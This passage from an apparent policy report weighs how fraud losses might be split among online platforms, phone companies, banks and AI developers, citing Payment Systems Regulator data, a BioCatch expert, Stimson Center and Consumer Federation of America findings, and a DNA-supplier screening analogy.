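| Where the scam begins | Share of cases | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Online platforms | 69% | 30% |
| Calls and texts | 12% | 31% |

Making platforms pay would affect most fraud cases, while involving phone companies would affect far fewer cases but about as much money. The PSR says technology and phone companies must play their part, and it plans to publish which platforms fraudsters use. Publicity alone may not achieve much. Frontier Economics found little evidence that the PSR's publication of banks' fraud figures directly changed how banks prevented fraud, whereas making banks pay did.

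Banks should still pay some of the losses, because they can see the payments and they hold the mules' accounts. Jonathan Frost of the fraud-detection company BioCatch told Muncaster that platforms need to act on what they can already see, but that banks are often the last line of defence. A sensible division would make each company pay a share of the losses it could have prevented cheaply. Working out those shares is difficult when a scam passes through an advertisement, a chat app, two banks and a cryptocurrency exchange.

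Making AI developers pay a share of the losses would be even harder. Investigators often can't tell whether a model wrote a message, let alone which one, and a developer of open-weight models may have no record of the user. If fraud is limited mainly by the ability to cash out, blocking the text would also have prevented few of the losses. The case for making developers pay is stronger when their service supplies the scarce input and they can see the misuse, as with an image generator that undresses people in photographs.

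The law reflects these divisions only loosely. The Stimson Center's *The Accountability Gap* finds that existing laws cover many parts of a scam, including trafficking, fraud and laundering, but that authorities apply them unevenly. In the United States, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) complains that anti-money-laundering regulation and consumer protection remain separate, although the same transfer often concerns both.

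A DNA supplier that screens orders carefully pays for the checks and loses the orders it refuses, while a careless competitor saves the money and may get those orders. A national law requiring every supplier to screen would remove that advantage within the country, but customers could still order from abroad.
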